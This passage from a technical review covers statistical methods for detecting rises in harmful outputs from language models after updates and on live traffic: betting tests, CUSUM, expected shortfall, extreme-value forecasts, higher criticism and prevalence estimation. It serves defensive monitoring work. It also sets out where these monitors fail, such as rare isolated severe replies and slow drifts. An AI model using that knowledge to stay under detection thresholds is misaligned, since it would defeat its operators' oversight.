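After each batch of prompts, the software retrains the network on all the pairs so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible on the next batch. The network can therefore adapt to whatever change has occurred, such as a rise in middling scores, without the operator specifying it in advance. The bets remain fair because the software bets on each batch before training the network on it.

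The tolerance, ε, permits small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference in average φ that any network of this type could produce. If the distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. But tolerance also delays the alarm. In the example of 1% growth, dividing by e^ε with ε = 0.0038 raises the number of pairs needed from 301 to about 487. With ε = 0.01, the wealth would no longer grow.

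For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small safety-trained models (versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on 50,000 unsafe answers, saving ten copies of each, called checkpoints, during the process. They tested the original models and the checkpoints on prompts from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text. Perspective API, an automated tool for rating comments, scored the replies for toxicity.

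With α = 0.05 and no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the baseline in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples. It needed fewer samples for checkpoints that had changed more. To measure false positives, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the two sets of replies. The false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. This matches the theory, although they ran the comparison only 24 times per model, so a single false alarm would make the rate 4.2%.

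They also ran a KS test after every 25 samples, up to 4,000, each time using all the scores collected so far. Repeated testing like this should raise the false alarm rate.

| Model compared with itself | False alarms, repeated KS test | False alarms, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | 8.3% | 0% |

Richter and colleagues present this as evidence of inflation, but 8.3% is only two runs out of 24. With up to 160 looks at the data, one would expect a much larger effect. The paired design may explain why the effect is so small. Two replies to the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so the two samples are more alike than the KS test assumes, which makes the test conservative. The theoretical argument against repeated testing is much stronger than this experiment.

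### How much change to tolerate

Richter and colleagues then tested a change that a developer might make without thinking about safety. They fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and describing computer code. Average toxicity rose in all five. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, even more so than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

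The lowest tolerance was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature and longer replies. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs, each with 4,000 samples. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the baseline, and at high tolerances the results were consistently negative.

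One version caused three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerance settings, a rate of 12.5%. With a true rate of 5%, three or more false alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this doesn't show that the guarantee failed. The estimated distance may also have been wrong. For heavily changed checkpoints, the estimates kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data, and had not settled when the data ran out.

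This makes a figure such as 0.0038 hard to interpret on its own. An operator can sensibly compare it with a change they already accept, but the result depends on which change they pick. In a separate translation experiment, Richter and colleagues based the tolerance on the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the tolerance was about 0.0072, and the test distinguished that model from a better translator in nearly all runs after 100 samples. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the examples had a much larger effect, so the tolerance was 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference between that model and another translator whose average quality score was about 50% higher. The test worked as designed, but few operators would want to ignore a change of that size in safety scores.

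Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, which may not appear in general testing at all. Even when they do appear, the limit on the multiplier makes them hard to detect. Because φ stays between −½ and ½, one pair of replies can at most double the wealth, so going from 1 to 20 takes at least five severe replies, even if the bettor loses nothing in between. If the current model produces a severe reply to 0.05% of prompts, five of them take about 10,000 prompts on average, far more than the 2,000 in the main experiment.

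The test also requires the baseline model to still be available, and it doubles the computation for each prompt. It is best for checking a new version before or shortly after release. If the model stays the same but users start asking for more dangerous things, the test will correctly find no change in the model, so it can't replace a monitor on live traffic.

### Betting on live traffic

On live traffic, a long quiet period before a change can also delay the alarm. Suppose the bettor's wealth shrinks by an average of 0.1% per output for 10,000 outputs, falling to about 0.00005. If a change then makes it grow by 1% per output, it needs about 1,300 outputs to reach 20, instead of 301.

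The solution is to start a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every output and keep the old ones running. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe two ways to combine these bets. A CUSUM version uses the largest wealth among them. A version named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts adds them all up, which needs only one stored number:

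M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × multiplier_t

With so many bets running, raising an alarm at 1/α guarantees only that the average run length is at least 1/α. It no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to α. With a limit of 20, the guaranteed average is 20 outputs between false alarms. An operator who wants that average to be at least a million needs a limit of a million. At 1% growth per output, a new bet takes about 1,390 outputs to reach that limit. Raising the limit from 20 to a million makes the guaranteed average 50,000 times longer but the delay less than five times longer.

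Zhou and colleagues also avoid running a baseline model in parallel. Their method compares each new item with a fixed calibration set from before monitoring began. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it improves as the set grows. The method controlled false alarms well with as few as 30 calibration items in experiments on three real text or image datasets, including one from an AI system that writes up medical consultations. For safety scores, 30 is probably too few, because a set that small will usually contain no violations, and the bettor would have no basis for judging how unusual a violation is.

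The fixed-length KS monitor from Leong's main experiment is still highly competitive when changes are abrupt. Leong's betting test detected every change in 120 changed streams and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged ones. But KS was faster when both methods had the same 500 reference scores, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

In an earlier version of the paper, Leong claimed that the betting test detected weak changes better than KS, but withdrew the claim because the betting test had 500 reference scores and KS had only 100. With equal numbers of reference scores, KS detected a gradual change to a 30% share of shifted prompts just as often as the betting test, and did so after about 72 prompts instead of 123. The advantage of betting is its control of false alarms, and there is little evidence so far that it detects changes in safety scores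 faster. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) extends the method to tests that use human labels.

Leong also tested a betting method that keeps 50 bets running at once. With the same settings for all four classifiers, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for KS. But it was much less sensitive for some classifiers. In a simulation where the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected the change in 13% of streams scored by Llama Guard, while KS detected it in 97%.

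### A small, constant share of shifted traffic

Most of Leong's experiments replaced all the traffic at once. In a simulation closer to ordinary monitoring, only 4% to 30% of the prompts in each 5,000-prompt stream changed.

| Method | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Average delay at that share | Average delay at a 12% share | False alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
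| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 | 8% |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 | 88 | 6% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 | 97 | 4% |

At a 12% share, KS detected the change in 55% of streams, while CUSUM detected it in all of them. The simulation didn't include shares below 4%, so CUSUM and EWMA might be able to detect smaller shares than those tested.

The KS test does badly here because it uses only the scores in its window. A 4% share changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.04, but two samples of 100 scores differ by 0.19 or more about 5% of the time by chance alone. Sliding the window along the stream allows more tests, but each still uses only 100 scores.

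A CUSUM can combine evidence from shifted prompts that arrive far apart. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.087, as DeBERTa's did, and a shifted prompt scores about nine standard deviations above the mean. It adds 8.5 to the CUSUM, and each ordinary prompt then removes about 0.5, so the effect lasts about 17 prompts. At a 4% share, shifted prompts are 25 apart on average, and an alarm requires several to arrive close together by chance. At 12% they are about eight apart, so the next one usually arrives before the effect of the last has gone. This may explain why the delay falls from 931 to 88.

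The simulation has several weaknesses. Leong drew the shifted scores from a normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale, instead of using a classifier's actual scores. The parameters came from one classifier, DeBERTa, and one kind of change, reworded harmful prompts. Each method started exactly when the change began, so none was tested on a long quiet period first. The simulation used only 20 changed streams for each share.

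The false-alarm rates were unequal as well, although Leong had aimed for 5% for each method. A method that raises more false alarms usually detects real changes sooner, so a fair comparison needs equal rates. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to find where a model starts making things up within a single answer, compares its detectors at equal false-alarm rates. In Leong's simulation, KS had the highest rate, which should have helped it, but it still did worst. CUSUM raised three false alarms in 50 streams (6%) and EWMA raised two (4%), so the simulation gives no good reason to prefer either.

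### False alarms on mixed harmless traffic

Users of a real service write stories, ask for code and hold long conversations, and a classifier may score these differently even when they are all harmless. Leong tested this with 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and found the fivefold rise in false alarms mentioned earlier. About half of the prompts came from WildGuardMix, the dataset used for the original reference scores. The rest were general chat, multi-turn conversations, creative writing and a small amount of code.

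With limits set on the original prompts alone, the false-alarm rate for KS rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the limits using the mixed collection, the rate fell to 2.6%. KS had detected a real change in the distribution, but the change was harmless.

Real traffic could cause even more false alarms. Before the test, Leong removed all prompts that scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. The remaining stories still had a noticeably different distribution and were the main cause of the test's false alarms. An operator can't filter live traffic this way without also removing the outputs that matter most.

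The results for CUSUM conflict. Its false-alarm rate reached 100% in the run that produced the KS figures, but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not resolve the discrepancy and makes no claim about how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic. A rate of 100% is plausible, because a new source of occasional high scores affects CUSUM in the same way as a small share of harmful prompts. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, CUSUM's good results in the low-share simulation are a reason to try it, but not to rely on its limits without testing them on real traffic.

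### Setting the limit and responding to an alarm

As with the minimum KS, the safest way to set a limit is to check it against the service's own past traffic, which requires plenty of data. Leong set the KS limits near the top of the highest values from 50 harmless streams, so each limit depended on only the second- and third-highest of them. Another 50 streams could have given a noticeably different limit.

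The test streams should also cover as much traffic as the monitor will see between reviews. Leong's false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% were for streams of 500 prompts. At those rates, a monitor would raise a false alarm roughly once every 5,000 to 25,000 prompts. That might be acceptable for a small service, but a service with a million prompts a day would get 40 to 190 false alarms daily. Using hourly or daily totals instead of a continuously sliding window would create fewer chances for an alarm, but would lengthen the minimum delay.

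Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, and suspending a feature. The operator also has to decide which reference the monitor will use when it restarts. If the operator keeps the old reference, a lasting but harmless change, such as a popular new story-writing feature, will keep causing alarms. Switching to recent traffic as the reference will stop the alarms even if the change was harmful. It is therefore better to keep the old reference until reviewers have read a sample of the new outputs.

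## Watching the highest scores

In an earlier example, 0.05% of a chatbot's outputs jumped to four standard deviations above the mean score, which barely moved the mean. The KS statistic also barely changes, because it can't exceed the share of outputs that moved, or 0.0005. A difference that small would be statistically significant only with about 15 million outputs per period.

The violation count needs only about 100,000 outputs, but it can stay the same while the scores above the threshold rise. To detect this rise, an operator needs statistics that depend only on the highest scores.

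### Percentiles, shortfalls and maximums

A *high quantile* is a score that only a small share of outputs exceed. Q(β) denotes the β quantile, so Q(0.999) is the 99.9th percentile, which one output in 1,000 exceeds. Q(0.999) doesn't depend on how far above it those outputs score.

*Expected shortfall* does, because it is the mean of the worst share of scores:

ES(β) = [1/(1 − β)] × ∫ Q(u) du, from u = β to 1

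For β = 0.999 and a million outputs, the expected shortfall is the average of the 1,000 highest scores. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk (VaR), and expected shortfall is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *SHARP* (2026), a one-off evaluation of social harms, compares the safety of models mainly by their expected shortfall over the worst 5% of prompts.

Suppose the 1,000 highest scores one week have log-odds of 3 (500 outputs), 4 (400) and 5 (100). The next week they have log-odds of 3 (500), 4 (300) and 9 (200). The 99.9th percentile is still 3, and the number of outputs above 0.9 hasn't changed, but expected shortfall rises from 3.6 to 4.5. On raw scores it would rise only from 0.968 to 0.971, because all of these scores are already close to 1.

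A higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse content. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) prints three outputs that the toxicity classifier Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a murder threat in a piece of fiction, a rant about a football club, and a quoted argument. These scores measure the classifier's confidence that an output is toxic, so a rise in expected shortfall may show only that this confidence has increased. Someone has to read the outputs to find out whether they are more dangerous.

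The *expected maximum* is the average highest score in a random batch of k outputs. For scores between 0 and 1:

expected maximum = ∫ [1 − F(s)^k] ds, from s = 0 to 1

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used the expected maximum score to measure how easily early language models produced toxic text. They took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had five models continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. They also reported the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the expected maximum was 0.52 and the probability was 50% after harmless openings, compared with 0.75 and 87% after toxic ones. The two measures ranked the five models in the same order, so the expected maximum added little to that comparison.

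The expected maximum also rises with k, the number of outputs sampled. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, it was 0.44 for 25 outputs and 0.65 for 100. A chart of each day's highest score would therefore tend to rise as traffic grew. This didn't affect Gehman and colleagues, who evaluated fixed models once, but an operator monitoring live traffic should average the highest scores from random batches of a fixed size.

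### How precise these statistics are

The standard error of a quantile depends on f, the height of the distribution's curve at that point:

standard error of Q(β) = √[β(1 − β)/n] / f(Q(β))

High quantiles are imprecise because the density curve is very low at the top of the distribution. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple estimate of the standard error of expected shortfall. Every score below Q(β) is raised to Q(β), and the standard deviation of the adjusted scores is divided by (1 − β)√n. The table applies both formulas to normally distributed scores, with results in standard deviations of the scores.

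| Statistic | Standard error, 10,000 outputs | Standard error, 1 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 0.120 | 0.012 |

With 10,000 outputs, the worst 0.1% is only ten outputs, so one unusual conversation can move either of the last two statistics noticeably.

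Expected shortfall still works well for detecting the jump at the start of this section. It rises by about 0.41 standard deviations, and detecting that rise takes roughly 21,000 outputs per period, about a fifth of the number required when counting outputs above three standard deviations. Counting outputs above 3.9 standard deviations would take about 19,000, but the operator would have had to know where the scores would land to choose that threshold in advance. These figures are rough because they are based on about 20 outputs in the worst 0.1%.

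### Limits on the worst outputs

Researchers have mostly used these statistics to set limits before release. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose a chatbot's standing instructions, or prompt. The company runs each candidate prompt on a sample of user queries, scores the replies, and calculates an upper bound on a statistic such as a quantile or expected shortfall. It keeps only the prompts whose bound is acceptable.

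In one example, a company has 25 candidates and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will have a toxicity score below 0.05. This guarantee is weak at scale because up to 75,000 of a million replies could have any score.

A stricter guarantee needs far more data, at least with the simplest of these bounds, which uses the same margin everywhere on the cumulative distribution. With 10,000 outputs and 95% confidence, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is too wide to bound the 99.9th percentile below the maximum possible score. Doing so takes about 1.8 million outputs. Zollo and colleagues also use bounds that are tighter at the ends of the distribution.

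Chen and colleagues instead adjust a classifier's blocking threshold to keep the expected shortfall of *human* toxicity ratings below a target. They generated 40 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To avoid paying for human ratings, they substituted Detoxify's scores, and they used a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the imperfect classifier. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

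For each possible threshold, they found the worst "human" rating among the responses that the classifier would let through. Using 60% of the prompts, they then chose the highest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on expected shortfall met the target. Expected shortfall stayed within the target on the other 40%. Their method was less conservative than two older ones, so the model had to discard and regenerate fewer responses. That number fell further when the classifier agreed better with the "human" ratings.

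The strictest setting covered the worst 10% of prompts, or about 600 of the 6,000 used to set the threshold. The worst 0.1% would have been six prompts, too few for the same approach to work well.

Neither method monitors a service over time, and both assume that later traffic will resemble the sampled prompts. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to known shifts in traffic, while Chen and colleagues say that their guarantee may fail after a shift. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) comes closer to monitoring because it controls expected shortfall over a sequence of outputs. Its tests include simulated streams in which highly toxic responses gradually become more common.

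### Extrapolating to rarer outputs

An operator may want to know how high the one-in-a-million score is after seeing only 100,000 outputs. Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate it. For a wide range of distributions, the scores above a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

share of the scores above u that also exceed u + y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how spread out these scores are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly they become rarer as they get higher. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each equal increase in y removes the same fraction of the remaining scores. If ξ is positive, very high scores are more common than when ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum.

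The operator fits σ and ξ to the scores above u and then extrapolates. If ζ is the share of all outputs above u, the score that one output in N exceeds is:

u + (σ/ξ) × [(Nζ)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(Nζ) if ξ = 0

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs have log-odds above 0 (a score above 0.5), and the fit gives σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0. We would then expect about one output in a million to have log-odds above 0.8 × ln 10,000 ≈ 7.4, a score of about 0.9994.

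This estimate is fragile because extrapolation magnifies small errors in ξ. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m for m scores above the cut-off, or 0.03 here. Values of ξ from −0.06 to 0.06 are therefore plausible, and they give estimates from 5.7 to 9.8 even if σ is exactly right. With only 100 scores above the cut-off, the range would be 3.4 to 21.

Engineers already use this method, called peaks over threshold, to find anomalies in industrial processes (*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, 2024). *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a streaming version that updates the alarm limit as data arrives. This version monitors over time, but like any rolling reference, it can hide a slow rise.

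### Why the scale matters, and how to check the fit

Because safety scores can't exceed 1, a fit to raw scores can be badly wrong. Zhou gave 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each of four small open models and scored the replies with Detoxify. Fits to the top 5% of raw scores gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which suggests that extremely high scores are common and have no upper limit. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, a fit to the top 1% gave ξ = −1.01, which suggests a hard maximum.

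Both results come from the scale. Most replies scored close to zero, so the high scores seem to spread very far upwards, but they cannot exceed 1 and many cluster just below it. Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and refitted the top 1%. All four values of ξ were then between −0.18 and 0, and the fit passed a standard test for every model.

However, a fit can pass its test and still use too few scores to estimate ξ reliably. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. Every fit passed, but each used only 100 scores. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes at least 1,570 scores above the cut-off in each group.

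The choice of cut-off can also produce a false result. Zhou compared the models at five cut-offs, and two models seemed to differ clearly at one of them but not at the cut-offs on either side. An operator should therefore plot ξ over a range of cut-offs and distrust any conclusion that depends on a single cut-off.

Zhou found no evidence that ξ distinguished the models once their means and expected shortfalls matched. However, only one pair of models matched closely enough to test, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set in advance. ξ may therefore still be useful elsewhere, but expected shortfall on log-odds is the safer choice for routine monitoring.

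### Forecasting from the ten highest values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extrapolation to estimate risks before release. Instead of a classifier's score for one output, they measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to that prompt. This can be 0.1% even for a prompt the model nearly always refuses. They converted p to an unbounded scale:

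ψ = −ln(−ln p)

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" converts p, the probability that a prompt produces a given behavior, into ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. The paper assumes that for the highest values of ψ, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. It fits a line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extends it. For example, if one prompt in 100 has ψ above −2 (p = 0.06%) and one in 1,000 has ψ above −1.5 (p = 1.1%), the line predicts that one in 100,000 has ψ above −0.5 (p = 19%).

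In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the values of ψ was too low in 72%. But the forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average.

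A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 on the probability scale.

All of this is evaluation before release. Jones and colleagues suggest that the highest elicitation probability could serve as a live warning signal, but they didn't test that. They also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

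Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even when that assumption holds. The forecast is too low if the line curves upwards beyond the test set, or if later traffic includes a dangerous kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set. They tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast, which worked in their experiments but is a much bigger step than changing a monitor.

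Past data doesn't include prompts that use a newly discovered jailbreak. An operator can extrapolate from that data to estimate how high scores will go if nothing changes, but not to rule out higher scores.

Developers with access to a model's internals can also estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more frequent and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful output in 500 tries. The estimate still depends on which prompts the developer considers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often models use excessive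 resources, found that its estimates varied substantially between sets of prompts.

### Higher criticism

*Higher criticism* is a test for a few unusual values among many ordinary ones. Formally, it tests whether all scores come from the reference distribution F or whether a small share ε comes from another distribution G. The operator doesn't have to specify ε or G.

Each output first gets a p-value, the share of reference scores at least as high as its own. With the n p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is:

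HC = the maximum over i of √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

This amounts to checking the violation count at every possible threshold. At each one, the statistic divides the excess over the expected count by the variation expected from chance. KS uses the same excess without dividing it, so large excesses in the middle of the distribution mask small ones at the top.

Suppose 60 of a million outputs jump to scores just above the level that one output in 10,000 normally exceeds.

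| Share normally above the threshold | Expected count | Observed count | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,060 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 160 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A count at any of the other three thresholds would miss the change, as would the KS test, the mean and the day's highest score. Higher criticism detects it. The operator sets the alarm limit by simulating unchanged data, so the limit accounts for the search over thresholds.

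The higher criticism test is most useful when the unusual outputs are rare and none stands out by itself. The maximum is enough to detect a single output with an unprecedented score, and the mean is better when many outputs have shifted slightly. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) showed that, for normal data and very large samples, the test succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even though the best test requires knowing the size and frequency of the unusual values. Because higher criticism uses only p-values, it also applies to other distributions, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) lists several where it is just as effective.

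*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that the theory assumes F is known, but an operator has only a sample of reference scores. If the reference period also has a million outputs, its count of about 100 is uncertain too, and the excess in the example falls from 6.0 to about 4.2 standard deviations. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) mentions tests for when F is unknown but symmetric, though safety scores are rarely symmetric. It is better to use a reference several times larger than the period under test, and to ignore p-values below about 1/n, because a single output in that range can push the statistic over its limit.

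Higher criticism also assumes that outputs are independent. One user could easily produce all 60 of the extra high scores in the example, so the operator should keep only each user's highest score from each period before running the test. An alarm then means that unusually many users are getting high-scoring outputs, but a single user who gets 60 of them counts only once.

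## Estimating the rate of harmful outputs from scores

The five-bin example showed that outputs scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 had become 62% more common, but not how much more harm the chatbot produced. To estimate the prevalence of harmful outputs from scores, the operator needs human labels for a sample of outputs. If those labels come from an earlier period, the operator also has to assume that some relationship between scores and harm has stayed the same.

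Suppose reviewers labelled outputs from the reference period and found the harmful shares in the second column below. The last two columns apply those shares to a million outputs from each period.

| Score | Harmful share | Harmful outputs, reference period | Harmful outputs, current period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.05% | 450 | 430 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 1% | 600 | 800 |
| 0.3–0.6 | 5% | 1,250 | 1,850 |
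| 0.6–0.9 | 25% | 3,250 | 5,250 |
| 0.9–1 | 80% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 7,150 | 9,930 |

The reference prevalence is 0.72%, more than three times the violation rate of 0.2%, because most harmful outputs score below the threshold. Real classifiers also miss many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them in tests by Hu.

### Two assumptions

The harmful share at each score is the *calibration curve*. If the curve hasn't changed, the operator can multiply each bin's current share of outputs, qᵢ, by its harmful share from the reference period, cᵢ:

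current prevalence = Σ qᵢcᵢ

This gives the total in the last column, or 0.99%, an increase of 39%.

The operator could instead assume that the *class-conditional distributions* have stayed the same. These are the score distributions of harmful outputs alone, h, and of harmless outputs alone, g. In that case only the proportions of the two groups can change, and for a prevalence of θ:

qᵢ = θhᵢ + (1 − θ)gᵢ

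The mean score is then a weighted average of the two groups' means, which gives a simple estimate:

θ = (current mean − harmless mean) / (harmful mean − harmless mean)

If we place each output at the midpoint of its bin, harmful outputs in the reference period had a mean score of 0.652 and harmless ones 0.076. The current mean is 0.093, so the estimated prevalence is about 3.0%, three times the estimate from the calibration curve.

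The same formula works with the violation rate in place of the mean. In the reference period, 22.4% of harmful outputs and 0.04% of harmless ones scored above 0.9. Because the violation rate is still 0.2%, the estimate is still 0.72%.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes median sweep, which repeats this calculation at many thresholds and takes the median. In the example, thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give estimates of 5.5%, 3.2%, 1.9% and 0.72%, with a median of about 2.5%. If the class-conditional distributions were stable, these estimates would differ only by sampling error. They differ by much more than that, so the distributions must not be stable here. A true prevalence of 3.0% would also have raised the violation count from 2,000 to about 7,100.

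The calibration curve has no equivalent check, because an unchanged curve is compatible with any distribution of scores. Only new labels can show whether the curve has changed.

### Why one estimate dampens a change and the other amplifies it

Suppose the true prevalence doubles to 1.43%, while harmful and harmless outputs keep their old score distributions. The calibration-curve estimate rises only to 0.93%, because many of the additional harmful outputs land in bins where most outputs used to be harmless. The harmful share in those bins has risen, but the operator is still using the old shares, which on average give a harmful output only a 30% chance of being harmful.

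Now suppose the calibration curve is stable and the true prevalence is 0.99%. Most of the rise in the mean score comes from harmless outputs that score higher than before. The class-conditional method assumes that the distribution of harmless outputs' scores doesn't change, so it attributes the whole rise to harmful outputs replacing harmless ones. Each replacement raises the total score by only 0.58 on average, so explaining the rise takes many replacements, and the method estimates a prevalence of 3.0%.

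The methods also fail differently in extreme cases. With the curve in the example, the first estimate can't exceed 80%, even if every output becomes harmful. The second is negative if the mean score falls by slightly more than 5% from the reference period, and software would have to report it as zero.

Wu and Resnick's simulations show how much the choice matters. They used 20,000 items in each period and up to 2,000 labels from the first period, where prevalence was between 20% and 31%.

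| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence, second period | Estimate from calibration curve | Estimate from class-conditional distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class-conditional distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

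The wrong assumption caused an error of at most 7.4 points with the strong classifier, but 36 or 65 points with the weak one. A better classifier therefore makes the estimate less dependent on an assumption that is hard to verify. But an estimate that is off by even 3 points would be useless to an operator whose true prevalence is below 1%.

### Which assumption suits chatbot outputs

Wu and Resnick suggest using cause and effect to decide what to assume is stable. A disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic may increase the number of patients without changing what a typical patient looks like, which favours assuming stable class-conditional distributions. On social media, the words in a comment cause readers to judge it toxic or not, which fits a stable calibration curve better. Reviewers of chatbot outputs also judge the text itself, so a stable calibration curve is probably the better starting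 assumption.

The harmful share of a score bin can still change even if reviewers would give every text the same label as before and the classifier would give it the same score. Suppose half the outputs between 0.6 and 0.9 in the reference period were violent stories, of which 10% were harmful, and half were chemistry answers, of which 40% were harmful. Together they give the 25% in the table. If all 8,000 additional outputs in this bin are stories, the harmful share falls to 19%. If they are all chemistry answers, it rises to 31%. The overall prevalence would be 0.87% in the first case and 1.11% in the second, rather than 0.99%.

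The operator can reduce this problem by fitting separate curves for different products or topics. Wu and Resnick also propose scoring the same labelled sample with two independent classifiers and comparing their later estimates under each assumption. The assumption that makes the classifiers agree is more plausible, although two classifiers that make the same mistakes could agree on a wrong estimate.

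### Choosing which outputs to label

In a random sample of 1,000 outputs from the reference period, about 900 would come from the lowest bin and only two from the highest. The operator can get a more precise estimate by using the scores to choose which outputs to label. A standard method, Neyman allocation, sets the number of labels in each bin in proportion to the bin's share of outputs times √[c(1 − c)], which measures how much the bin's labels vary.

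For the example, this means about 530 labels for the lowest bin, roughly 150 for each of the middle three and 21 for the highest. The standard error of the prevalence estimate falls from 0.27 to 0.12 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 4,900 labels to achieve the same precision. The operator needs a rough idea of the harmful share in each bin beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot.

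Sampling by score changes the mix of the labelled outputs, so the operator can't read the class-conditional distributions directly from them. Wu and Resnick recommend first fitting the calibration curve, then combining it with the full score distribution to restore the correct proportions.

The lowest bin remains difficult to estimate. If its harmful share is 0.05%, 530 labeled outputs will usually include no harmful ones. But if the true share were 0.2%, there would still be a 35% chance of finding none, and the overall prevalence would be 0.85% instead of 0.72%.

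### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick applied both assumptions to comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. Each day, they collected the stories that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter/X and kept those about subjects such as politics and economics. For each story, they took the same number of comments from every platform, so that a controversial story wouldn't count for more on one platform than on another. This gave them roughly 4,300 to 5,600 distinct comments per platform per day, which they scored with Perspective API.

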